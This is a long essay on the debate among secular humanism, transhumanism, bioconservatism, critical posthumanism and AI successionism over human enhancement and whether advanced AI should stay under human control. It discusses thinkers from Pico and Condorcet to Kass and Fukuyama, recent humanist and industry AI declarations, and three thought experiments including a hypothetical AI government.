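# Humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism: whose future should advanced technology serve?

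## What humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism mean

Humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism are groups of views about what people should become, and who should benefit, if technology can change what people are. Bioconservatism and AI successionism are also positions in this debate.

Humanists judge how people should live and what they should build by whether it serves human dignity, agency and flourishing. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) traces humanism to Greek and Roman thought and to Renaissance writers who turned from theology to human affairs, and dates it as a named tradition to the early nineteenth century. Its adherents held that human beings have reason, are free to make their own laws and, having no fixed destiny, are responsible for their own future.

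Transhumanists keep much of this and add that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. The philosopher Bostrom, who defends transhumanism, describes it in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Bioconservatives want to protect human nature, or the way people come into being, from technological redesign. Critical posthumanists, who work mostly in university humanities departments, reject the idea that human beings are the separate, superior centre of value. AI successionists think that artificial minds are humanity's rightful heirs and that it would be acceptable or good for them to take over.

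| Position | What its holders value | What they would change | Who inherits the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular humanism | Human dignity, freedom and flourishing | Ignorance, prejudice and avoidable suffering, using reason and science | Future generations of people, who choose their own course |
| Bioconservatism | Human nature as we have it, and an unengineered start in life | As little as possible in human nature itself; healing is welcome | Human beings recognisably like us |
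| Transhumanism | Well-being, greater capacities and individual choice | Ageing, involuntary suffering and the limits of the mind | People and their enhanced descendants, perhaps alongside artificial minds |
| Critical posthumanism | The ties between humans, other living things and machines | The belief that humans stand apart from and above the rest | No single heir: many kinds of being share the planet |
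| AI successionism | Intelligence or moral excellence, whatever kind of being has it | Who is in charge | Artificial minds, even if humans die out |

Secular humanists and transhumanists have each published a statement of their beliefs. Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* dates from 2022. *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, first appeared in 1998, and its current version dates from 2009. The other labels need more care. "Bioconservative", for example, is Bostrom's word for his opponents. He applies it to writers as different as the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose unease he suspects has religious sources, and Francis Fukuyama, who argues on secular grounds.

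Much of the writing about "AI successionism" also comes from critics. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, according to which successionists think it is wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* defines the term more broadly, including ideologies that see human replacement as simply inevitable. That seems too broad, because someone who expects replacement may dread it rather than endorse it.

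Humanist and transhumanist declarations both extend concern to non-humans. The humanist declaration affirms a duty of care to "all sentient beings", meaning all beings that can feel, and the transhumanist one advocates the well-being of all sentience, including future artificial intellects. The two camps differ more over what technology is for. Humanists International's members hold that "while science provides the means, human values must define the ends", whereas some of the transhumanists Farman describes see human intelligence as one stage in a larger unfolding of intelligence in the universe. On that view, technology serves ends that lie partly outside humanity. Farman finds that transhumanists claim both to be the Enlightenment's heirs and to be breaking with human history.

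### Why "posthumanism" misleads

The word "posthumanism" is ambiguous. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the literary theorist Herbrechter (2026) points out that it can be formed in two ways. If "-ism" is added to "posthuman", the word means a body of talk about posthumans, the beings that come after us. It can also be formed by adding "post-" to "humanism", in which case it means thinking that comes after humanism and does not involve replacing human beings.

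Transhumanists are interested in posthuman beings, by which they mean beings that descend from humans or were made by them, and whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Bostrom's examples are a healthy life of indefinite length, an intellect much greater than anyone's today, control over one's own emotions, and perhaps senses nobody has yet had.

Critical posthumanists are interested in the end of humanism as a way of thinking. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, Herbrechter (2025) says the movement plays with the idea of a world in which humanity is no longer central. The philosopher Braidotti (2016) sees it as combining criticism of the ideal of "Man" as the universal representative of the human, which in practice excluded many people, with criticism of the ranking of species that puts humans at the top. Neither criticism is about radically extending human life. As Herbrechter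 explains Braidotti's position, people whom humanists never counted as fully human may already be "posthuman", without any technology.

Two people can both call themselves posthumanists and want opposite things. Ferrando (2013) writes in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* that critical posthumanists can take an interest in migration into space, but because they draw on postcolonial thought, they cannot support the colonisation of space that transhumanists often write about. Ferrando also insists that the primacy of humans must not be replaced by the primacy of anything else, such as machines. This sets critical posthumanists against AI successionists as well, though a newcomer could easily think both groups have given up on humanity.

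Even careful writers confuse the meanings of "posthumanism". Rose, in *The discipline and the normative deficit*, says that for transhumanists, humans were A and become A+, while for posthumanists, humans were A and become not-A. This implies that posthumanists expect humans to give way to something else, but Herbrechter says that critical posthumanists do not focus on that. The humanist writer Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, uses "posthumanism" for a view that eliminates human consciousness, which neither Herbrechter nor Ferrando would recognise as theirs. It is safest to use "critical posthumanism" for the academic tradition and "posthuman beings" for the descendants people hope for or fear, and to avoid "posthumanism" on its own.

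Torres distinguishes between two kinds of successor. Some would be transformed humans, who might upload their minds to computers, and others would be machines that people build from scratch and that have no evolutionary tie to us. Torres also separates coexistence, in which ordinary humans live on beside these successors, from replacement, in which ordinary humans do not survive, but thinks coexistence would quickly lead to replacement. A person might welcome an enhanced great-grandchild as a successor but not an unrelated machine, or the reverse.

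### Therapy and enhancement

Much of the argument about changing people depends on whether a given change is therapy or enhancement. Therapy restores health, while enhancement raises a capacity above what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of corticosteroids for an allergy, which count as therapy because they return a patient's breathing to normal. In the entry's 2025 revision, surgery to strengthen an ankle is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one, who gains a competitive edge. Whether a drug or device is an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used.

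The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw because it depends on what health requires. One common answer compares a person with what is typical for human beings of similar age and sex. Treatment brings someone up to that level, and anything beyond it is enhancement. By this measure, a measles vaccine is an enhancement because it makes a child more resistant to the disease than an unvaccinated person typically is, yet almost everyone regards vaccination as ordinary medicine.

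Spectacles are hard to classify for a different reason. The Stanford entry lists them among everyday means of enhancing human capacities, but for a short-sighted student they only restore typical sight. Most people of sixty struggle with small print, so reading glasses would count as an enhancement if wearers were compared strictly with their own age group, though nobody worries about this. Ethicists also tend to reserve the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions, so a lens implanted in the eye could qualify when spectacles would not, even if the person saw equally well with both.

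One response is to define medicine by its relation to disease instead of by what is typical. The German bioethics centre DRZE does this, holding that therapy and prevention both relate to disease and enhancement does not. Vaccines then count as medicine. But the definition depends on what counts as a disease, and doctors and patients can coin new ones. According to the Stanford entry, cosmetic surgeons already justify their work as relief for diagnosable psychological suffering, and insurers ask for the diagnosis before they pay. In *Limits to human enhancement*, Hofmann (2017) likewise finds shortcomings in using appeals to nature, the distinction between health and disease, or the distinction between therapy and enhancement to decide where enhancement should stop.

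The distinction between treatment and enhancement is still meaningful. We can tell the injured cyclist from the healthy one, and the two may deserve different answers from a surgeon or an insurer. But the vaccine example shows that being an enhancement is not, by itself, a reason to object to something.

A second ambiguity is whether an enhancement has to be good for anyone. PhilPapers' *biological enhancement* page gives two rival definitions: improving a person's well-being and expanding a capacity. On the well-being definition, an enhancement that makes life worse is a contradiction in terms. The capacity definition rightly leaves the question open. The Stanford entry imagines faster reflexes that help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more prone to error. On the capacity definition, both pilots have been enhanced, even though only the military pilot is better off.

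### Three hypothetical cases

The disagreements are easier to see in specific cases. The three that follow are thought experiments, though the first two resemble today's speech implants and embryo screening.

**The speech implant.** Suppose a woman with paralysis can no longer speak. Surgeons place a device in her brain that detects the words she is trying to say and voices them, and she talks with her family again. Some years later, the maker sells the same device to healthy office workers, who use it to write faster than anyone can type. The operation is safe, every buyer consents, and before long most people in some offices have one. The Stanford entry suggests that this order of events is likely because most tools that could enhance people will first appear as treatments, and regulators who approve the treatment then have to deal with everyone else who wants it.

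A couple going through IVF have six healthy embryos. Their clinic ranks the embryos by predicted intelligence, and the couple choose the highest-ranked one. The prediction is probabilistic, so the child may turn out to be quite ordinary. No genes were edited, and choosing another embryo would have produced a different child, so the parents haven't made any particular child cleverer.

**The AI government.** Suppose the citizens of a country are considering whether to hand their government to an artificial intelligence that is conscious, is wiser than any human being, and cares about the people it would govern. They would go on living, in comfort and good health, but would no longer rule themselves. These assumptions set aside the fears of a hostile or stupid machine and of human extinction, so that we can ask whether anything else is wrong with handing over power. In *Handing over humanity*,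 Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected humanity to end up permanently under an AI's rule. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared human extinction more.

### What is good, whose good counts, and who decides

People who argue about such cases often treat three separate questions as one: what makes a life or a future go well, whose good counts and how much, and who has the right to decide.

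The Transhumanist Declaration addresses what is good, whose good counts and who decides. Baily and colleagues foresee "wonderful and exceedingly worthwhile enhanced human conditions". They include humans, animals and any future artificial minds among those whose good counts, and they favour wide personal choice over one's own body and mind. These answers can conflict. If healthy workers' free choices leave everyone more anxious and no happier, respecting personal choice conflicts with promoting general well-being, and the declaration contains no rule for ranking the two.

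Bioconservatives raise objections about what is good, whose good counts and who decides, though critics tend to answer them as a single complaint about dignity. On what is good, Kass fears that people who master their own nature will end up like contented cattle, without deep loves or longings. On whose good counts, Fukuyama fears that the weak will lose their protection if people stop believing in a special status that every human shares. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is mostly concerned with who decides. He worries that a child who learns that someone else programmed her genes may no longer feel free to choose her life, or stand as an equal to those who made the choice.

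Bostrom separates two meanings of "dignity": a moral status that entitles its holder to basic respect, and excellence of character. A cruel and foolish man has dignity only in the first sense. Bostrom argues that posthuman beings could have both kinds. He grants that some people might turn themselves into something degraded, but denies that this is generally a reason to take away everyone's right to choose. The form of his argument is sound, even if one thinks he is too relaxed about that possibility, because showing that a choice would be bad for someone doesn't by itself show that others may prevent it.

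Critical posthumanists, more than humanists or transhumanists, question whose good counts. Their best evidence is the history Farman recounts, in which humanists' supposedly universal idea of the human coexisted with barring women from politics, on the ground that they had less reason than men, and with enslaving and dispossessing people whom Europeans excluded from that idea. Rose objects that critical posthumanists and transhumanists both say too little about what is good, since neither group clearly explains why humans should embrace change at all. He notes that the limits transhumanists list as shortcomings did not prevent humans from creating the Sistine Chapel.

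AI successionists, as Samuel defines them, believe that machines could become our moral superiors and conclude that we should hand over the world to them. Even if the machines would be better than us, and their good would count for as much as ours or more, that conclusion needs a further premise, that better beings are entitled to rule or replace worse ones. People do not usually grant that premise to one another, and do not think, for example, that being kinder entitles someone to a neighbour's house.

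The same gap appears in the case of the AI government. By assumption, the machine knows what would make the citizens' lives go well and cares about all of them. These assumptions cover what is good and whose good counts, but not whether the citizens are entitled to hand over the decision. A vote in favour might not settle that question, because the arrangement would also bind grandchildren who had no vote.

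## Secular humanism: the case for human self-direction

Secular humanists argue that no god, ruler or law of history has set humanity's purpose, so people have to work out for themselves how to live, guided by reason and care for one another.

Secular humanists argue that people who claim to speak for a higher authority disagree about what it wants, and that nobody has found a method everyone can check for settling the disagreement. Even a believer who receives a command has to use human judgement to decide whether it comes from God and what it means. Secular humanists also argue that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that health, friendship and knowledge make lives better, whether or not anyone assigned us to pursue them. If both arguments are right, people have good reasons to improve life in this world and must decide for themselves how to do it.

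The argument needs the claim about value, because otherwise someone could accept that we have no assigned purpose and conclude that nothing matters. Humanists International's 2022 Amsterdam Declaration grounds morality in the ability of living things to suffer and flourish, and adds that it needs "no source outside of humanity". These statements fit together awkwardly, since a dog's pain lies outside humanity but is still a reason not to kick the dog. On a charitable reading, humans have to do the moral reasoning, but any creature that can suffer may give them reasons to consider.

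The declaration also provides the basis for a good argument from fallibility. Its signatories hold that no one is infallible and that their own opinions are not "revelations fixed for all time". If everyone can be wrong about how to live, people must be able to notice their mistakes and change course, which is hard once they have handed the decision to someone else. This argument gets weaker as that decision-maker gets wiser, so humanists can't rely on it alone.

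### From Pico to Sartre

The idea that people shape themselves began as a religious one. In *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, written in 1486, the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola tells a creation story in which God has given every other creature its nature before he makes Adam. With no fixed nature left to give, God leaves Adam to shape himself. Animals are born with everything they will ever possess and angels stay as God made them, but man can "be what he wills to be".

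Pico leaves man free only to choose his place in an existing hierarchy, and has no doubt that the higher places are better. God plants in man the seeds of every form of life, and man picks which to grow. If he lives by appetite he sinks to the level of plants and beasts, while reason and contemplation raise him towards the angels and finally to union with God. The historian Brian Copenhaver has argued that modern readers make Pico sound far more like a modern liberal than he was, since much of the speech is a programme for leaving the body behind and rising to God. Christian humanists, who trace human dignity to God, have at least as strong a claim to Pico as secular humanists do.

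The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, kept the idea of human ascent but removed God from it. In *Progress of the Human Mind*, he set out to show that "nature has set no term to the perfection of human faculties". This is the Enlightenment idea of perfectibility, that human beings can keep improving without any fixed limit. He wrote the book in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest, and he died in prison soon after leaving hiding.

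Most of the improvement he had in mind was social. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he hoped for equality between nations, more equality within them, and better human beings, chiefly through education, science and fairer laws. He also expected medicine to lengthen life, with no limit anyone could set, until people died only from accidents or the slow wearing out of the body, though he denied that anyone would become immortal. He wondered whether parents might pass on improved strength, sharper senses and perhaps greater intelligence to their children. A humanist text from the 1790s thus presents radical life extension and heritable enhancement as a continuation of the progress begun by schools and good laws.

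Pico could appeal to God to explain what makes a change an improvement, but Condorcet was less clear. He mostly assumed that more reason, more equality and longer lives were better, and he thought that progress would never reverse while the earth and the laws of nature stayed as they were. Few humanists would repeat that prediction after the twentieth century, but the case for self-direction doesn't depend on it.

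In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1945, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) compared a person with a paper-knife. Someone who makes a paper-knife already knows what it is for, so its essence comes before its existence. The same would be true of people if God had made them. Sartre thought there was no God, and therefore no design or human nature for people to follow. In his view, people exist first and define themselves afterwards by what they do.

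Sartre denied that this makes every choice as good as any other. He argued that a person who chooses a way of life affirms its value for everyone, and so is responsible for all humanity. This step is weak, since a woman can become a nun without thinking that everybody should. His other conclusions hold up better. He rejected the kind of humanism that worships humanity for its achievements, because man is "still to be determined". He also accepted that humanity decides what it becomes and can decide badly. After his death, he wrote, people might choose fascism, and fascism would then be the truth about man.

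### Self-making and self-redesign

If the freedom to shape ourselves is what is best about us, secular humanists need to explain why we should shape only our characters and institutions, and leave our genes and brains alone. Pico and Sartre were writing about conduct and had no such technology in mind, but neither gave a reason why the choice of tool should matter, and Condorcet welcomed better bodies. The problem also appears in the history of the humanist movement. The biologist Julian Huxley presided over the 1952 Amsterdam congress that founded what is now Humanists International, and five years later he published an essay called "Transhumanism".

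A humanist could reply that human nature deserves protection, as bioconservatives believe. Anyone who accepts Sartre's argument that there is no human nature can't say this. Other humanists would have to explain which parts of our nature deserve protection and why, since ageing and cruelty are natural too.

A more promising approach is to keep freedom as the starting point and ask what limits follow from it. The ideal of self-making covers only what a person does to herself, so a woman who improves her own memory can appeal to it, but parents who select their child's traits can't. They may have a different justification, such as sparing the child a disease.

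John Stuart Mill set another limit on self-direction in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would permanently give up the freedom that justifies letting them decide for themselves. A humanist can object in the same way to a drug that leaves people contented and unable to question their contentment. Few enhancements are like that, though. A better memory or another thirty healthy years would give most people more choices.

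In his lecture, Sartre denied that there is a human nature, but he thought that all people share a human condition: they find themselves in a world, have to work, live among others and die. Ending death would change that condition, so Sartre's account might not apply to posthuman beings. That wouldn't show that it would be wrong to create them or become one.

Secular humanists therefore have grounds for regulating enhancement and banning some forms of it, but not for rejecting it in principle. An argument for a general ban needs another premise, such as the belief that human nature is a gift from God.

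### What organised humanists have agreed

Humanists International's Amsterdam Declaration affirms everyone's right to the "fullest possible development compatible with the rights of others", but doesn't specify whether development includes acquiring capacities that no human has had. It describes personal development as the lifelong "cultivation of creative and ethical living", which sounds more like education than brain implants, but it also calls for science and technology to enhance human well-being. A transhumanist could therefore endorse the whole text, as could a humanist who finds implants repellent.

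They have been more definite about AI. On 6 July 2025 their general assembly adopted a statement of ten principles, which Humanists UK had drafted with advice from AI experts, according to its *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). The statement, Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), opens with the firmest principle, that AI must never displace human judgement or responsibility and that decisions that deeply affect people's lives must "always remain in human hands". Other principles concern democratic control, the sharing of wealth, fair pay for artists, and long-term risks to human survival, but none of the ten concerns altering human beings.

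That gap reflects a choice of priorities. In a 2026 advocacy statement, Humanists International said humanists are interested in AI because it raises old questions about what it means to be human and because it may damage people's well-being. The organization said the declaration is mainly about the possible damage. This focus makes it easier to find allies. When Humanists UK pressed ministers to adopt the principles, it also welcomed Pope Leo XIV's warnings about AI and human dignity (*UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles*, 2026). A statement about what humanity should become would probably have divided Humanists UK and the Pope.

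In their 2022 declaration, the members accepted a duty of care to all sentient beings. In their 2025 declaration, they treated AI purely as a tool whose ultimate value lies in its contribution to human happiness. They recognised responsibilities to other animals but did not consider whether an AI might one day be able to feel. If one could, the 2022 duty would cover it, but the 2025 text would give no guidance on what people owed it.

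### "Humanist superintelligence" and "pro-human" AI

Technology companies and campaigners have recently taken up humanist language too. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a new team there. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every task. Suleyman proposes more limited systems for particular fields such as medicine and clean energy, with restricted autonomy and always under human control. "Humans matter more than AI", he writes. In a companion article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he adds that such AI "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

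Microsoft had commercial reasons for the announcement. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported it as a sign that the company wanted to catch up in the race to build human-level AI. Even so, the plan could require Microsoft to give something up, because the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025). In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models with meaningful human control as the overriding aim. It was not yet training models on these principles and planned to use a revised version from 2027, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

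The technical promise is open to doubt. Suleyman's main example of a specialised system is MAI-DxO, which diagnoses illnesses by asking questions and ordering tests. He reports that it scored 85% on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whereas human doctors reached about 20% at most. But MAI-DxO is what he calls an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates general-purpose language models. Its success is therefore poor evidence that companies can do without general AI. The figures also suggest that always giving doctors the final decision could harm patients, if doctors are wrong more often than the system. A humanist can reply that the patient should decide whom to trust.

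Suleyman is also unclear about why humans matter more. If the reason is that today's AI feels nothing, the ranking could change. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Suleyman would consider giving AI models rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with "forever". His only answer to what humanity should become is the hope that people will "keep improving, engaging and trying, as we always have".

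*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Signatories agree with the "spirit" of principles that go further than Suleyman's. The principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. They would also require off-switches, deny AI systems legal personhood, and forbid companies to design systems that would deserve it. The last demand would avoid Suleyman's difficulty, because humans would never have to decide whether to keep an AI with a claim to rights subordinate if nobody built one.

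People who disagree about religion, sex and taxes appear to agree that humans should stay in charge. The signatories listed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, trade unions and evangelical leaders. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters that the organisers published, 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe.

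They would find it much harder to agree on what future humans should pursue. In the preamble, the institute condemns an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself", but a humanist who follows Condorcet might welcome some alterations while opposing replacement. None of the numbered principles concerns human enhancement, and the signatories include London Futurists, a group with long-standing links to transhumanism. The principle closest to an answer is a ban on AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which protects people's ability to choose a future without specifying which one.

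### Whose humanity?

Critics have long objected that the "Man" of humanist writing was European, male and white. Farman describes the exclusion of women from politics and of colonised and enslaved people from humanity itself, which supports the objection. Condorcet campaigned against slavery and in 1790 argued that women should have the vote. Yet in the chapter where he looked forward to equality between nations, he expected the growing European population of the Americas to civilise the "savage" nations there or make them disappear.

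Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian struggle for independence, ended *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) by accusing Europeans of talking endlessly about Man while murdering men wherever they found them. Sartre, who wrote the preface, was by then calling European humanism "an ideology of lies". But Fanon did not give up on humanism. He urged colonised peoples to stop imitating Europe and "set afoot a new man", for Europe's sake as well as their own.

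In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter argues that Europeans treated their own local idea of a human being as universal, which she sees as a deeper problem than hypocrisy. In the Renaissance this idea was the rational citizen, and Wynter counts Pico's self-shaping Adam among its sources. Later it was the successful competitor in evolution and the economy. People who didn't fit came to look like defective humans. One of her examples is Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who argued in Valladolid in 1550 and 1551 that Spain could justly subdue the indigenous peoples of the Americas because they lacked full reason. Wynter still wants an account of humanity, but one that no single group defines in its own image, and her subtitle begins "Towards the Human, After Man".

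Critical posthumanists such as Braidotti and the theorist Donna Haraway draw on similar history to argue against putting humans at the centre, but the history doesn't require that conclusion. Excluding people from humanity was wrong largely because they were as human as those who excluded them, which is a humanist reason. But if Wynter is right, the standard has to change as well as the number of people admitted. If reason determines rank, people whom the powerful judge less rational rank below others, and everyone will rank below machines once machines reason better than people. Humanists who base moral concern on the capacity to suffer and flourish avoid this ranking, but they find it harder to explain why humans should count for more than other animals.

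### The three cases

A secular humanist does not object to the speech implant that lets the paralysed woman talk to her family, or in principle to selling it to healthy office workers. But when most of the office has one and a worker could lose their job for refusing it, the choice is hardly self-directed. This is a reason to pass laws that protect workers who refuse and stop employers from accessing the implant's data, but not to ban the device.

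The couple choosing an embryo can't defend their choice as self-making, but it doesn't wrong the child, who would not otherwise have existed. Sartre would say that a predicted score doesn't settle who she will become. A humanist who accepts Wynter's criticism should still dislike the clinic's ranking because it makes one trait the measure of a better human being. This gives the humanist a good reason to argue with the couple, but only a weak reason to stop them.

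Humanists should refuse the AI government, at least if the handover is permanent. Humanists International's members are already committed to having humans make such decisions. The Pro-Human principles allow people to choose whether to delegate decisions to AI but rule out an irreversible loss of control, so their signatories might accept a trial that voters could end. A permanent handover resembles Mill's contract of slavery, and it would also bind the citizens' grandchildren. If humanists refuse, some people will suffer from mistakes the machine would have avoided, because by assumption it would govern better. A humanist who cares only about happiness should therefore accept its rule. One who refuses has to show that governing ourselves is part of a good life as well as a means to one, and neither the Amsterdam nor the Luxembourg Declaration contains an argument for that.

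## Bioconservatism and Christian humanism: the case for protecting human nature

Christian humanists and bioconservatives think that human nature is something we receive, and that we should hesitate before redesigning it. Secular humanists who start from freedom find it hard to explain why anyone should hesitate. Christians can explain this by appealing to God, and several secular thinkers have looked for an explanation that doesn't depend on him.

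Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching on human dignity and artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026. His case against transhumanism begins with how people see one another. If we treat a human being as a "project to be optimized", he argues, some lives will start to look "less useful, less desirable or less worthy". Someone with dementia performs badly at almost everything, but for Leo her dignity never depended on performance, because it comes from God. He adds that people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them". This is plausible, since parents learn patience from a child who needs them, and people who know they will die have a reason to forgive each other soon.

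Leo concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He takes the longing to be more than human seriously, but thinks only grace can satisfy it. In Christian teaching, grace is God's free gift of a share in his own life, which no implant could supply.

He welcomes technological progress that "alleviates suffering and unlocks new possibilities", but he fears a society that gains power without growing morally, leaving people "having more" without "being more".

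Optimising people doesn't logically entail looking down on some of them. A physiotherapist can work to improve patients' bodies without thinking less of the patients who don't improve. But Leo has a point about what happens to a culture. Employers already sort people by output, and if workers could buy enhancements that raised their output, employers would have more to sort by.

The claim about limits is harder to apply. The qualifier "often" is sensible, but it doesn't specify which limits help. Leo agrees that the courage people show in illness is no reason to let illness continue, so he needs a way to distinguish the limits we should lift from those we should keep. "Unlocks new possibilities" doesn't provide one, since a transhumanist would say the same of another fifty healthy years. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has tried to make this distinction without theology, arguing that radical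 enhancement would deprive people of experiences they value as human beings.

### A gift and a task

Two months earlier, the Vatican had published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, in which a group of Catholic theologians give a fuller account of the humanity that Leo wants to protect. They describe a person's identity as both a gift and a task. People are born with a body and a family they didn't choose and, the theologians add, with a dignity that comes from God. They then have to decide what to make of all this, which the theologians compare to sewing a suit to one's own measure instead of putting on a uniform. Unlike Pico and Sartre, who left people to shape themselves with no given nature to work from, the Commission holds that people start with a nature they have been given.

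Its members regard the desire to go beyond ourselves as part of being human. They approve of it when it means opening ourselves to God, but reject it when it means replacing or suppressing the human. They write that people need a "saving relationship", not an "evolutionary leap". (Some Catholics have been friendlier to evolutionary hopes, notably the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.) They suggest that anyone who wants to enhance humanity should worry less about planning a transhuman future and more about whether every family can afford to bring up its children.

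The argument depends heavily on the word "gift". A gift is a reason for gratitude, but people can alter a gift and still be grateful for it, as a woman might when she rewires a house inherited from her grandmother. To show that gratitude requires leaving a gift as it is, one has to know what the giver wanted. Catholics think they know something about this, and their theologians conclude, for instance, that people should accept their sexed body as a gift and not treat it as material to modify. Many secular humanists would reject such conclusions.

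They are more tentative about disability, which they call delicate ground. They deny that God directly wills congenital disabilities, and suggest that a disability can be part of who someone is and even an opportunity for wisdom and beauty. One can believe that and still offer a cure to anyone who wants it. They are less careful with posthumanists, whose outlook they call a form of escapism that begins from a "radical devaluation of the human". Critical posthumanists have protested against the encyclical.

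### Can disgust be wise?

Leon Kass, who later chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, made the best-known case for trusting our disgust at a new technology. He draws on Genesis, but his argument doesn't require a belief in God. His subject was human cloning, which became a serious question in 1997 when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words. One of his examples is incest between father and daughter, even with consent. Almost everybody is sure it's wrong without being able to fully explain why, and someone who objects only to the genetic risks of inbreeding seems to have missed something. Kass concludes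 that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the widespread horror at cloning as timidity or superstition.

He is right that a moral conviction can be sound before anyone has worked out the reasons for it. But he offers no test for telling wise disgust from foolish disgust. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* recounts the critics' reply that disgust is an evolved response to things like spiders and a poor basis for policy.

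Kass's record doesn't help his case. In 1972 he warned that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. Bostrom recalls that others in that decade expected children conceived by IVF to suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived, which turned out to be false. In the cloning essay, Kass suggests that parents arguably harm a child by conceiving it out of wedlock, and he mentions passing on the AIDS virus in the same sentence, a pairing few readers would make now.

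Kass's reasons are stronger than his appeal to disgust. People would keep comparing a clone with the person whose genes she shared. Her makers would also have chosen her genes in advance, which Kass thinks turns begetting a child into manufacturing one. A friend asked him whether, if humans had always reproduced asexually, he would have to defend that as natural and condemn sex as a dangerous invention. Kass answered that no such humans could exist, because sexual desire made the higher animals sociable and gave people love and longing. That may be true, but then he values sex for what it has given us rather than for being natural. A defender of an enhancement can likewise point to what it would give us.

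In any case, most enhancements don't disgust anyone. It's hard to shudder at a better memory.

### Human nature and equal rights

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) makes the political argument that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He starts from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that nature had not created some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. On Fukuyama's account, societies extended rights to women and black people when they realised that the supposed natural differences didn't exist. If rich parents can buy better genes for their children, such differences might become real. He therefore wants governments to steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from redesigning people. In Christianity Today's interview *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he warned that the engineered classes would "not be by nature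 equal and therefore not entitled to equal rights".

The argument depends on that "therefore", and Jefferson himself gave a reason to doubt it. He wrote to the French abbé Henri Grégoire in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of anyone else's person or property. People already differ greatly in intelligence, yet we don't give more intelligent people extra votes. The philosopher Allen Buchanan explains this by arguing that basic moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act, and answer to others for it, meets the threshold, and greater ability doesn't raise their status further. On this view, enhanced people would have the same basic rights as everyone else.

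Bostrom adds that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it away from anyone else. He also doubts that two separate classes would form. He expects a range of differently modified people who overlap with the unmodified, and points out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but don't.

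Buchanan's threshold addresses only part of Fukuyama's worry, because it concerns the rights people have, whereas Fukuyama also worries about whether others will go on respecting those rights. Jefferson owned slaves all his adult life, so a sound principle isn't enough to secure that respect. The threshold also leaves out newborns and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, who can't reason about how to act. Fukuyama has the same difficulty. He calls the human essence "Factor X", and a reviewer for The Christian Century reports that it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, most of which newborns lack. Christian humanists avoid the problem because they think God loves a person whatever her abilities.

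Fukuyama also has an argument that doesn't depend on rights. In *Transhumanism* (2004), an essay for *Foreign Policy*, he claims that our good traits depend on our bad ones. People who never felt jealousy would never feel love, he argues, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves, so changing one trait would change others in ways nobody can foresee. Genes do sometimes have linked good and bad effects. People with two copies of the sickle-cell variant get a serious blood disease, while those with one copy have some protection against malaria. But this isn't true of every gene. A writer for the American magazine *Reason* asks whether fixing a gene for suicidal depression would make anyone less human, given that most people never become suicidal and drugs already relieve depression in many who have it. How much caution a change needs depends on the evidence about it, and heritable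 changes need the most because later generations would inherit any mistakes.

### The designed child

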